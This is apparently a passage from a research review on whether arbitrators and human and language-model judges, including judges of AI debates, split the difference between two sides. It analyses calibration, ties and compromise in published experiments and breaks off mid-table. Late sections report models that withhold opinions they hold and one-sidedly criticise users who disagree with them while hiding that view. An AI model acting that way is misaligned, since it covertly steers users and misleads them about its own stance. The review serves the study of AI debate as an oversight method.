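An arbitrator could also please both sides by ruling for one in one case and for the other in the next. Colvin and Pike looked for this in the overall success rates, which were mostly far from 50%. Their test is weak because rates pooled over many arbitrators cannot show whether a particular arbitrator alternates between the same two parties.

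George adds motives for compromise that are unrelated to future fees. An arbitrator may take a shortcut because the valuation is too complicated, or may think fairness requires softening the law. In one survey of experienced American arbitrators, a quarter said they felt free, at least some of the time, to follow their own sense of fairness even when it conflicted with the applicable law.

Tribunals of three have a further reason to compromise, since they usually need a majority. If each party's appointee supports that party, the chair may have to bargain with one of them to reach a decision. The award can then be a compromise that none of the three would have chosen alone.

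Defenders of arbitration reply that compromise is bad for an arbitrator's business. William Park, an international arbitration specialist quoted by Weber and colleagues, argues that successful arbitrators build their reputations on understanding difficult cases, and that members of a tribunal gain more by showing each other intellectual integrity than by urging a wrong result. Boyle and Lewin say that arbitrators who make middling awards may lose future work, because parties generally don't want a compromise on the value of their claims.

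This reply is plausible, but two features of the market weaken it. Arbitration is private, so most future clients can't read an arbitrator's past awards and must rely on what other lawyers tell them. All arbitrators also share the damage to arbitration's reputation, while an arbitrator who avoids offending either party keeps the whole benefit.

Some of these motives could have counterparts in a language model trained on people's approval, although this is conjecture. Such a model has no fees to protect, but if its raters disliked one-sided verdicts, it could learn to give each side something. It could also learn to skip careful calculation if a middling figure with a plausible explanation earned as much approval. Training on disputes with known answers would discourage unwarranted compromise by lowering the model's reward for it, as a reputation for accuracy is supposed to discourage it among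 arbitrators.

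## Judges of AI debates on questions with a known answer

Most experiments on AI debate use questions with known answers, whereas researchers can rarely look up the right award in a wage dispute or commercial claim. The experiments can therefore show whether a judge's credence ended up closer to 50% than the evidence warranted. Almost all of them make the judge pick one of two answers, so any splitting appears only in the probability or confidence the judge states with it.

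A rough check needs only two averages. If a judge's credences all follow the shrinkage formula with the same λ, then:

λ = (accuracy − average confidence) / (accuracy − ½)

A judge that is right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 65% has a λ of 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. A negative λ means overconfidence. The check works only if the judge's confidence is a probability, it can miss opposite errors that cancel out, and it becomes unreliable when accuracy is close to 50%.

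### People judging debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team, to act as debaters and judges. GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in some sessions, but the judges were always human. The judges gave a probability at every turn and decided when to stop.

| Advocates | Sessions | Accuracy | Calibration error of final verdicts | Average score |
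|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| AI debaters | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| AI consultant | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted the verdicts into ten-point bands of stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. This average does not show whether the judges were overconfident or underconfident, so the researchers also plotted accuracy against confidence.

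In debates between people, judges who were less than 90% confident tended to be right more often than they expected, which is consistent with shrinkage. With a human consultant, judges in the same range were overconfident, and consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time. Hearing an opponent therefore seems to have made judges slightly underconfident instead of overconfident.

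Judges in all four settings were overconfident when they claimed more than 90% confidence. In human debates, they were right in 88% of the cases where they claimed at least 95%. Faulty questions explain part of this gap, since Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have matched the official answers only about 92.5% of the time. Haste explains some of the rest, because in a third of the mistaken verdicts the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides. No single value of λ fits these judges, because shrinkage should be largest where the evidence is strongest, and they were overconfident there.

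Judges of debates between AI systems gave many credences between 50% and 60%. A judge who says 55% and is right 55% of the time is perfectly calibrated, so these credences need not reflect splitting the difference. The AI debaters gave judges little evidence, producing about a third as much new quoted text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations. The credences also came from every turn, including early ones. Counted this way, AI debates had the lowest calibration error of the four settings. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the many credences near 50%, where their judges were better calibrated than elsewhere.

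The final verdicts in AI debates were less well calibrated, and excessive caution can't be the whole reason. Without the deduction for extra rounds, the average score was about −1, the same as for a judge who always says 50%. Yet these judges were right 78% of the time, and stating 78% in every debate would have scored −0.76. A judge who only shifts their probabilities towards 50% still scores better than −1 on average. The judges must therefore have lost points through confident mistakes, which score very badly under this rule. A wrong verdict at 99% confidence scores −6.6.

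Khan and colleagues found clearer signs of shrinkage. Their 21 human judges read debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo about similar stories and were right 88% of the time. The judges reported at least 75% confidence in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were correct. The other verdicts were therefore right about 77% of the time, although the judges had reported only 55% to 75% confidence in them. If that confidence averaged 65%, the judges' λ for these verdicts was about 0.4.

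The scale's upper limit of 95% can't explain caution below 75%, but a lack of feedback might. After their initial training, the judges never learned which verdicts were right, so they couldn't find out that they could be more confident. That explanation doesn't work for Michael and colleagues' judges, who saw the correct answer after every debate.

### People who already have an opinion

Judges who have never read a story start with no opinion about it, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested people with strong opinions about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half held sceptical ones. They judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks, before and after hearing from one or two GPT-4o advocates.

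The researchers measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a credence and the outcome, where lower is better. Accuracy also affects the score, so a useful baseline is the score of a judge who always states the group's average accuracy as a credence.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating the average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 |
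| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 |

Debate roughly halved the excess over this benchmark, from 0.039 to 0.021, while consultancy more than tripled it, from 0.029 to 0.095. The judges were overconfident overall both times, so their remaining error was the opposite of splitting the difference.

Some of the error comes from the scale. Judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and some gave less than 50 to the answer they had just chosen. Taken literally, these ratings mean that they thought the other answer was more likely. The published rates at which judges changed their minds imply that, before the debates, judges were right about 57% of the time when their confidence was 40 or less, 56% when it was between 40 and 70, and 70% when it was above 70. Judges who gave a rating of 30 probably meant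 that they were unsure, but the Brier score counts it as a 30% chance that their answer was right.

Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may also come from the judges' practice and the way they were selected. The 51 debate judges came from the 68 people who had already judged consultancies, and the researchers chose them partly for their thoughtful answers.

Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each participant only one session. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known topics in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it supported research into such flights and then gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued the cases. The full study collected 507 human judgments, about half of them from people who began with a false belief about the general topic,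 such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

| Protocol | Judges | Accuracy, before → after | Average confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 89 | 50.6% → 58.4% | 53.1 → 57.1 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57.4 → 73.4 |

The debate group's improvement is unlikely to have come from judges changing their answers at random, although random changes could have raised accuracy somewhat because the group started below 50%. Of the 54 judges who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. Consultancy changed at least as many minds as debate did, but judges switched about equally often whether they had been wrong (41%) or right (44%).

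The confidence ratings ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", and it is unclear what probability they represent. The debate judges were overconfident on either of two readings. If a rating of 68 means a 68% chance of being right, they were about 10 points too confident. If 0 means a pure guess and 100 means certainty, 68 corresponds to 84%, and they were 26 points too confident. The choice of reading matters more for the related claims, where a rating of 57 nearly matches the 58.4% accuracy if it is a probability but means 79% on the other reading.

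This ambiguity is a serious weakness when judges must choose one answer, because splitting can then show up only in their confidence ratings. An experimenter can avoid it by asking for the probability that a particular answer is right, as Michael and colleagues did, and explaining that 50% means no preference.

A near-even split in judges' picks can also look like a middle verdict when the judges themselves are not undecided. Among the judges who started with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, which left the group almost evenly divided, but their average confidence rose from 61 to 70.

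Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study. Part of the extra gain from voting is arithmetic, because a majority picks the more popular answer more often than individual judges do. With three independent judges, individual accuracy of 41% gives a majority accuracy of 37%, and individual accuracy of 58% gives 61%.

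Confidence weighting works only if confident judges are right more often, and they were. Across the debates, judges with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, so the most confident people were still too confident. Letting judges discuss the case did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. It evidently did not make them more moderate either, since their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

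The direction of people's errors seems to depend on how hard the task is:

| Human judges of debates | Accuracy | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | too cautious |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | too cautious below 90% confidence, too sure above |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 70% | too sure |
| Carro and colleagues | 58% | too sure |

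Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect, in which people tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Other differences between the experiments may also have mattered. In the story debates, a computer checked the quotations, so judges had some evidence they could trust. In the COVID-19 debates, the advocates could cite misinformation as well as reliable sources. Prior opinions may also have made judges more confident. Whatever the cause, people drift to the middle after hearing two strong cases only in some debates, mostly those where the evidence allows them to be right more often than they realise.

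### Language models with no assigned opinion

Khan and colleagues also gave GPT-4-Turbo the transcripts that their human judges had read. They measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as its next word, rather than by asking it. The model was consistently overconfident on debates where the human judges had been underconfident. When the two answers swapped places, it sometimes reversed its verdict but remained more than 98% sure.

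Much of the other evidence on LLM judges covers only accuracy, which shrinkage doesn't change. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had equally strong or weaker models judge debates by Gemini Pro 1.5 on nine sets of questions. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all nine. It also led to more accurate verdicts than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read an article the judge couldn't see, but otherwise it gave little or no advantage over the judge alone.

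In one variant, Kenton and colleagues let an AI system argue for the answer it believed, either alone or against an opponent. Judges agreed with the system less often when it had an opponent. This made the judges slightly less accurate when the system was right but much more accurate when it was wrong, and the net effect was useful. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that judging debates may be unfamiliar to models, since they are trained mostly to answer questions directly.

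In Khan and colleagues' tournament, judging by weaker models produced a narrower range of debater ratings than judging by stronger ones. Because the ratings came from forced picks, the narrower range means that good debaters lost more often to bad ones. It doesn't show how sure the judges were, so it isn't evidence that they were reluctant to call any debater much better than another.

Carro and colleagues provide better evidence because they recorded each model's confidence as well as its answers. In these runs, the researchers did not tell the model what to believe. The last column shows the result of applying the rough check to the published averages, with confidence treated as a probability.

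| Judge | Accuracy, before → after | Average confidence, before → after | Implied λ, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 86.0 → 84.7 | −0.02 → −0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 87.2 → 87.1 | −0.07 → 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.5 → 89.8 | −0.09 → −0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 94.6 → 95.4 | −0.07 → −0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 96.1 → 96.9 | −0.07 → −0.02 |

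Only GPT-5.2's improvement in accuracy was statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline narrowly missed significance. The models could answer most of the questions correctly before the debates, so they had little room to improve. Carro and colleagues suggest this as a reason why people gained more.

The models' confidence hardly changed, moving by less than one point in four of the five and falling by 1.4 points in Claude Sonnet 4. If two opposing cases pulled these judges towards the middle, their confidence should have fallen much further. Only GPT-5.2 has a positive λ after the debate, because its accuracy rose while its confidence stayed the same. With fewer than 200 judgments per model, none of the λ values after the debate is clearly different from zero.

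Smaller models had a strong position bias. Gemma-3-4B was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 27.3% of the time when it spoke second. Its average of 47.5% therefore reflects a preference for the first speaker. In the runs where the researchers gave the model an opinion, its average confidence was at least 93, even when most of its answers were wrong.

### Language models told what to believe

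To imitate people with prior opinions, Carro and colleagues told the models to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. With these instructions, confidence did fall after every debate.

| Judge | True belief: accuracy | True belief: confidence | False belief: accuracy | False belief: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 86.6 → 82.2 | 13.1% → 8.1% | 82.8 → 79.9 |
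| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 86.6 → 80.3 | 16.7% → 5.6% | 77.2 → 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 95.0% | 89.8 → 87.6 | 17.7% → 26.8% | 86.6 → 83.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 97.9 → 94.2 | 3.5% → 20.2% | 94.3 → 87.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 97.1 → 95.9 | 6.1% → 7.6% | 95.8 → 87.4 |

With a true belief, GPT-5.2's answers became almost perfect while its confidence fell by six points, and the rough check gives a λ of 0.39. Because this group contains only cases where the instructions pointed to the right answer, any confidence below 100 will look too low, as if the judge were drifting to the middle. With a false belief, the same model was right 5.6% of the time and still reported a confidence of 75. Over both groups, it was right about half the time with an average confidence of 78, which is far too high.

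The fall in confidence may still be a real response to hearing the other side, but it doesn't depend on having two opposing advocates. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence fell more after hearing one consultant (6.0 points on average) than after hearing two debaters (3.7 points). The instructions also asked the model both to keep its assigned view and to be open to persuasion, so a lower rating may reflect these conflicting instructions rather than the balance of the arguments.

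Panels of models with assigned beliefs benefited less from voting than people did. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the majority's accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, and the confidence-weighted vote rose from 52.5% to 55.3%. Neither gain was significant, and panels of seven did no better. Copies of one model probably share too many mistakes for voting to correct them.

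Carro and colleagues also asked panels of three to agree on a verdict. There were only two possible answers, so judges who disagreed could not compromise, and some had to change their answer. Judges in the minority did so 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When the panels did not have to agree, discussion improved accuracy only if they mixed different models, and the gain was significant only for panels of seven, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

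The evidence therefore suggests that models without an assigned opinion don't split the difference, but it rests on averages. A judge could be too cautious in close debates and too sure in lopsided ones and still have an average confidence that matches its accuracy. To rule this out, experimenters would need to sort a model's verdicts by confidence, as Khan and colleagues did for GPT-4-Turbo, use questions the model could not already answer, and let it declare a tie.

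## Language models judging questions on which people disagree

Judges of debates with known answers can seldom declare a tie, because one side is always right. On a question such as whether people should become vegetarian, a tie may be the best verdict, and a judge who always names a winner may be making the opposite mistake to splitting the difference. The closest direct test is *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, in which Radharapu and colleagues gave five language models 905 questions on which people disagree and always allowed a neutral verdict. The models were mostly neutral when they answered the questions themselves, but usually took sides when they judged other people's arguments.

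### The no-consensus benchmark

The questions come from ten datasets, and each has two possible answers.

| Source of disagreement | Dataset | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Scruples | 100 | Is it wrong to dislike a Valentine's gift? |
| Moral dilemmas | MoCa (moral) | 43 | Should doctors paralyse one patient to save four from paralysis? |
| Causes | MoCa (causal) | 78 | Did a father who was late for the school run cause his son's injury in a neighbour's car? |
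| Ambiguous stories | αNLI | 100 | Which of two events better links a story's beginning to its end? |
| Unsolved problems | KUQ | 84 | Are there parallel universes? |
| Taste | written for the study | 100 | Is live music more enjoyable than recorded music? |
| Controversies | ProCon | 100 | Is the DREAM Act good for America? |
| Controversies | ConflictingQA | 100 | Were Adam and Eve real historical figures? |
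| Social norms | Social Chemistry | 100 | Is it rude to bite your nails in public? |
| Social norms | NormAd | 100 | Should people give gifts with both hands? |

Each model worked in four modes:

- **Answering.** The model answers the question and may say "both", "neutral" or "debatable".
- **Pairwise judging.** The model reads one argument of up to 100 words for each answer, and picks the better one or declares a tie.
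- **Pointwise judging.** The model gives each argument a score from 1 to 10, and equal scores count as a tie.
- **Debate.** Two copies of the model argue for three rounds, and a third copy reads the transcript and picks a side or declares a tie.

The judges saw each debate in both orders, and only a declared tie counted as one, so position bias could not pass for neutrality.

### How often the judges tied

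The table shows the share of neutral answers or ties, as a simple average over the ten datasets.

| Model | Answering | Pairwise | Pointwise | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 6% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 11% | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 0.3% | 38% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 0.4% | 29% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 13% | 33% | 38% |
| Average | 70% | 6% | 39% | 33% |

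GPT-4o's results on vegetarianism varied with the task. When it answered the question directly, it set out both cases and called the decision a personal one. As a pairwise judge, it picked the argument for vegetarianism all three times because it found that argument more comprehensive and better sourced. As a pointwise judge, it scored that argument 8 every time and the opposing argument 7 twice and 8 once.

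These verdicts are compatible. Under the pairwise prompt, the judge picks the assistant that gave the better answer, taking into account helpfulness, depth, creativity and detail. A judge can treat a question as open and still rate one essay on it above another. The fall from 70% to 6% is therefore weak evidence that the models stopped being neutral on the questions themselves.

The debate prompt makes a fairer comparison, since it asks which answer is correct. Judges declared a tie in 33% of debates, less than half as often as they gave neutral answers. If hearing two opposing cases made these models more neutral, ties should have been more common than neutral answers.

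However, judges declared ties more often after a debate than in pairwise judging, both on average for every model and in 45 of the 50 combinations of model and dataset. Three rounds of rebuttal may have led the judges to see merit in both sides. The prompts may also explain the difference. The debate prompt mentions a tie three times before it lists the permitted verdicts, and defines it as both answers being equally correct or incorrect, while the pairwise prompt mentions a tie only at the end. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could use the debate prompt throughout and show some judges only the opening arguments and others the full transcript.

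### Where the pattern breaks

Llama 3.1 8B is the main exception. It tied after debate almost as often as it gave neutral answers on its own, and on some datasets more often. On the ambiguous stories, 10% of its own answers were neutral, while 59% of debates ended in a tie. On the gift-giving and similar norms in NormAd, the share rose from 54% neutral answers to 68% ties. For the 70B version, it rose from 8% to 23% on the stories. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that debate may help these models recognise that both views are valid. But Llama 3.1 8B tied in 45% to 75% of debates on every dataset, whatever the subject, which looks more like a general tendency than a response to particular arguments.

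Pointwise judges also tied often on some datasets where the models rarely gave neutral answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral on 17% of the ambiguous stories but gave both sides equal scores on 82%. Radharapu and colleagues conclude from the judges' explanations that the judges rewarded reasoning and presentation more than the position taken, and often tied when both sides argued well. The scale also contributes to ties, because most arguments got high marks and the two sides' scores differed by only about one point on average, so scoring in whole numbers will often hide a small difference.

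Radharapu and colleagues tested each judge with debaters from all five models and found that the tie rate depended on the judge and hardly at all on the debaters.

| Judge | Lowest and highest tie rate across the five debater models |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8–11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20–27% |
| Mistral 7B | 32–38% |
| GPT-4o | 33–40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–65% |

They infer that judges keep their initial stance regardless of who is debating. The figures support a narrower conclusion, because a judge could declare ties equally often with two sets of debaters and still favour a different side with each. The experiment also varied the skill of both debaters together, so the two cases were always about equally strong. It therefore can't show whether a judge would declare fewer ties if one side argued much better, as a good judge should.

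### Ties between bad answers

GPT-4o declared ties most often when it had no arguments to read. In a side experiment, Radharapu and colleagues replaced the arguments with bare answers such as "yes" and "no". On the nine datasets they report, GPT-4o as pairwise judge declared a tie 77% of the time on average with bare answers and 11% with full arguments. With bare answers, the rate on questions of taste was 99%.

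The judge faulted the bare answers for their length, and when scoring answers one at a time, it gave almost every bare answer on questions of taste 1 out of 10. A tie between two answers it rates as useless doesn't show whether it treats the question as open, so this result doesn't establish that arguments move its verdicts away from the middle. The ties do suggest that GPT-4o had no strong preference for either answer, since it would otherwise have chosen one even without an argument.

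By contrast, GPT-4o declared a tie on only 7% of the ambiguous stories when it saw the bare answers, and it was neutral on only 26% when it answered for itself. It evidently treated most of these stories as having a right answer.

### How many ties would be right?

GPT-4o may have been correct about some of the stories. In one example from the benchmark, a man buys a rooster and then learns that roosters crow whenever they feel like it. The judge has to decide whether the rooster never crowed or the man built it a house. The first seems to contradict the ending, so a judge has good reason to pick the second.

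For three of the datasets, Radharapu and colleagues kept questions on which at most 70% of human raters gave the same answer. They compared the judges' verdicts with the human ratings, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. Tying is a good policy by this measure. If 70% of people say yes, a judge that always ties is 20 percentage points from the human split, while one that always says yes is 30 points away. Pointwise judges, which tied more, matched the human ratings better than pairwise judges.

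But a judge's task is usually to decide which side is right, not to predict a poll. Whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections is a factual question, and a tie is right only if the evidence is balanced. Radharapu and colleagues found that their judges tended to say "no" to scientific questions like this, on which studies had given mixed results. They acknowledge that people may disagree about which questions are open, and that developers may want a model to take a definite position on some of them.

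*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) proposes interpreting ties according to the answers being compared. A tie is a success if the two answers have the same substance, but if one is moderately better, the judge has missed the difference. This approach works when the experimenter knows how good the answers are. Nobody knows that for the no-consensus questions, so deciding whether a 33% tie rate is too high or too low requires first choosing a standard.

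The 70% rate of neutral answers also partly reflects the prompts, which encouraged neutrality. Some invited the model to acknowledge both perspectives if it saw merit in them. When Radharapu and colleagues asked GPT-4o the questions alone, its average rate of neutral answers across nine datasets fell from 71% to 38%. The drop was small for questions of taste (97% to 89%) but large for ConflictingQA (85% to 31%).

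### Newer models with a "conflicting" verdict

The five models in the benchmark date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated it on current ones. The nearest substitute is a fact-checking test in *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026). Four newer models read a claim and a set of evidence, then chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough evidence. The table covers 150 claims that the dataset's annotators labelled as conflicting.

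| Judge | Picked a side | Said "conflicting" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 37% |

Xu's prompt pushed the judges hard towards the middle verdict, "conflicting". It listed four situations that call for this verdict, instructed the judges not to reduce such cases to a refutation, and gave three worked examples. With a plainer prompt that only named the four verdicts, each of the four judges picked a side on 59% to 64% of these claims.

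The judges could often identify mixed evidence even on claims where they had wrongly picked a side. Xu asked them in a separate conversation whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. On claims where they had rightly picked a side, they answered yes only 8% and 12% of the time. The other two models failed a preliminary check of this method, so their results are hard to interpret. In another version of the test, the judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. When GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 still picked a side on a conflicting claim, they had listed evidence against that side about two-thirds of the time. The other two models had done so less than half the time.

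Some judges also made the opposite error, giving a middle verdict when the evidence favoured one side. Mistral Small 4 picked a side least often on mixed evidence, but it also called 18% of the one-sided claims conflicting. A low rate of side-taking can therefore mean that a judge overuses middle verdicts, and experimenters need one-sided cases to check for this.

Xu suggests that training may explain the shortage of middle verdicts, but does not test this. If developers score a model only on accuracy, admitting uncertainty scores no higher than a wrong guess, so the model does better on average by guessing. This would also explain why the judges picked a side on many claims with too little evidence.

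The labels deserve some caution. For example, the evidence on whether face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, refutes the claim for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The annotators labelled this claim conflicting, while a panel of older models labelled it refuted, which seems reasonable. Xu planned an independent human check of the labels but did not complete it. The experiment also had no advocates, since the judges read a neutral list of questions and answers.

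Picking a side can also be the better policy when one answer is better. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored answers separately and gave equal scores to both answers in 3,662 pairs where the reference standard preferred one. When it compared the same answers side by side, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and agreed with the reference in 78.5% of cases. GPT-5 could tell many of the tied answers apart but had used the scoring scale too coarsely to separate them.

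### Seeing both sides and still choosing

A judge may see strengths on both sides and still choose, because it cares more about one kind of strength. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities such as clarity, detail and correctness. Even when two judges preferred different answers overall, they agreed on which answer had more of a given quality in 85.9% of comparisons. (This figure leaves out two judges with severe position bias.)

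In one example, 19 judges compared two answers about home workouts. All of them found the second more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent opinion found the first more insightful. They split 8 to 11 on which was better overall.

Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each quality. The weights were stable within a judge but differed between judges, even when the researchers used the same quality ratings for all of them. On questions without an agreed answer, the choice of judge can therefore decide the winner even if every judge understands the arguments the same way. But agreement was weaker on some important qualities. Judges that picked different winners agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, so differing priorities don't explain every disagreement.

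This also defines a tie precisely, as a balance between the two sides' strengths under that judge's weights. With many qualities and unequal weights, an exact balance will be rare. A judge who adds up the strengths will almost always find a winner, however narrow the margin, unless the instructions specify how close the totals must be to count as a tie.

### Two opposed roles in one prompt

*Silent Arbitration* covers a different situation, in which the two sides are instructions. The researchers told a model to be two opposed characters at once and gave neither priority. They used eight pairs of characters, with 20 tasks for each pair. The pairs included a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest, a conservative and a progressive, and a risk-taker and a cautious person.

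DeepSeek-v3.2, another language model, labelled the form of every answer:

| Form of the answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Follows one character | 45% |
| Compromise that merges the two | 30% |
| Presents the two views separately | 23% |
| Refuses or asks which character to follow | 2% |

This is a conflict between instructions rather than between advocates. Each model was told to be both parties instead of an impartial judge, with no evidence to weigh and nobody trying to persuade it. The five models were also small or mid-sized: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a leading model would compromise between two debaters.

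As in Xu's experiment, the models detected more than they reported. When the researchers asked directly whether the two characters were compatible, 96% of replies mentioned a conflict or tension, but half of the answers to ordinary tasks did not.

The wording of the roles changed the form of the answers. Describing two separate characters led to more answers that kept the views apart, while blending their traits into one description led to more that followed one side. These changes shifted the mix of forms almost nine times as much as simple rephrasing did. The number of compromises therefore depends partly on the prompt, as does the number of ties.

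### Compromises that lean

DeepSeek-v3.2 also scored each answer's position from −2 (entirely the first character) to +2 (entirely the second), separately from its form. Of the 4,348 compromises, 35% were away from the midpoint. The lean was strong for some pairs:

| First character / second character | Compromises | At the midpoint | Leaning to the first | Leaning to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
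| Buyer / seller | 136 | 30% | 62% | 7% |
| Duty-based / utilitarian ethics | 282 | 46% | 22% | 32% |
| Exact figures / plain language | 954 | 53% | 2% | 45% |
| Risk-taker / cautious person | 660 | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Conservative / progressive | 493 | 76% | 3% | 21% |

The compromises scored an average of +0.08 over all eight pairs, which looks almost perfectly balanced because leans in opposite directions cancel out. About 55% of all answers favoured one side, counting both the compromises that leaned and the answers that openly followed one character. Only about 20% of all answers were compromises at the midpoint.

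The exact share of compromises that lean to one side is uncertain, since GLM-5.2's labels put it at 54% and a five-step scale has no separate score for a slight lean. Part of the buyer's advantage came from the order of the roles. Across all the buyer and seller answers, the average position was −0.99 when the prompt named the buyer first and −0.17 when it named the seller first. A count of digits supports the lean towards plain language, since models given both roles used far fewer digits than models told only to report exact figures.

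A verdict can therefore look like a compromise and still favour one side. Suppose an employer offers a 2% rise and a union demands 8%. An arbitrator who gives the employer's offer twice the weight of the union's, as in Farber and Bazerman's later estimate, awards 4%. This gives both sides something, but it is one percentage point below the midpoint. The award may still be correct if the facts support 4%.

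Replies that reach no verdict can also hide a preference. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, asked six recent models for help with contested questions. On public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. When the researchers made them choose a side, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of the questions, so it had often been withholding a strong opinion. Claude Sonnet 5 took a strong position on 4%.

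Such opinions can affect a model's replies even when the model does not state them. Across all the topics, 46% of replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position when the user favoured the side the model had rejected in the forced choice, compared with 16% when the user agreed with the model. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a view.

Pradhan and colleagues studied advice to users, so we can only infer that a debate judge would behave the same way. Their method would suit debates well, however. An experimenter should put the same debate to the judge in separate conversations, some that allow a tie and some that don't, to measure both how often the judge declares a tie and which side it picks when it must choose.

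## Language models deciding legal disputes

A court can give each side something by awarding part of the damages, dividing the fault or granting only some of the claims. Most legal experiments on language models leave out these outcomes, and the model is asked only which party should win. The results show how models handle close cases, but they are mostly indirect evidence of whether the same models would compromise.

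### Cases that divided the judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 hard questions from decisions of the US federal courts of appeals, which usually hear cases in panels of three judges. They used only cases in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's model o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. The researchers told it to make the two sides equally strong and to change the names so that other models would not recognise the case.

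The researchers asked three models each question 20 times, with the randomness setting at zero. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner.

| Model | Unstable questions | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The measure is strict, since a single different answer in 20 makes a question count as unstable. On many of their unstable questions, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro changed the winner only occasionally. All three models are now several generations old.

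A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. In each pair, the model had weighed the arguments differently. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models upheld the restriction only when they found that it did not.

The instability depended more on the model than on the case. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, and about 12 would be expected if the models' instability were unrelated. An unstable question may therefore be close for a particular model even if the law is not evenly balanced.

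### Close cases and coin tosses

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the variation may come from tiny differences in arithmetic between the servers that run the models. If a judge must pick the likelier side and its credence in side A varies from run to run with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the winner can change when its average credence is close to 50%.

| Average credence in A | Share of runs that pick A | Chance that 20 runs include both verdicts |
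|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | almost 100% |
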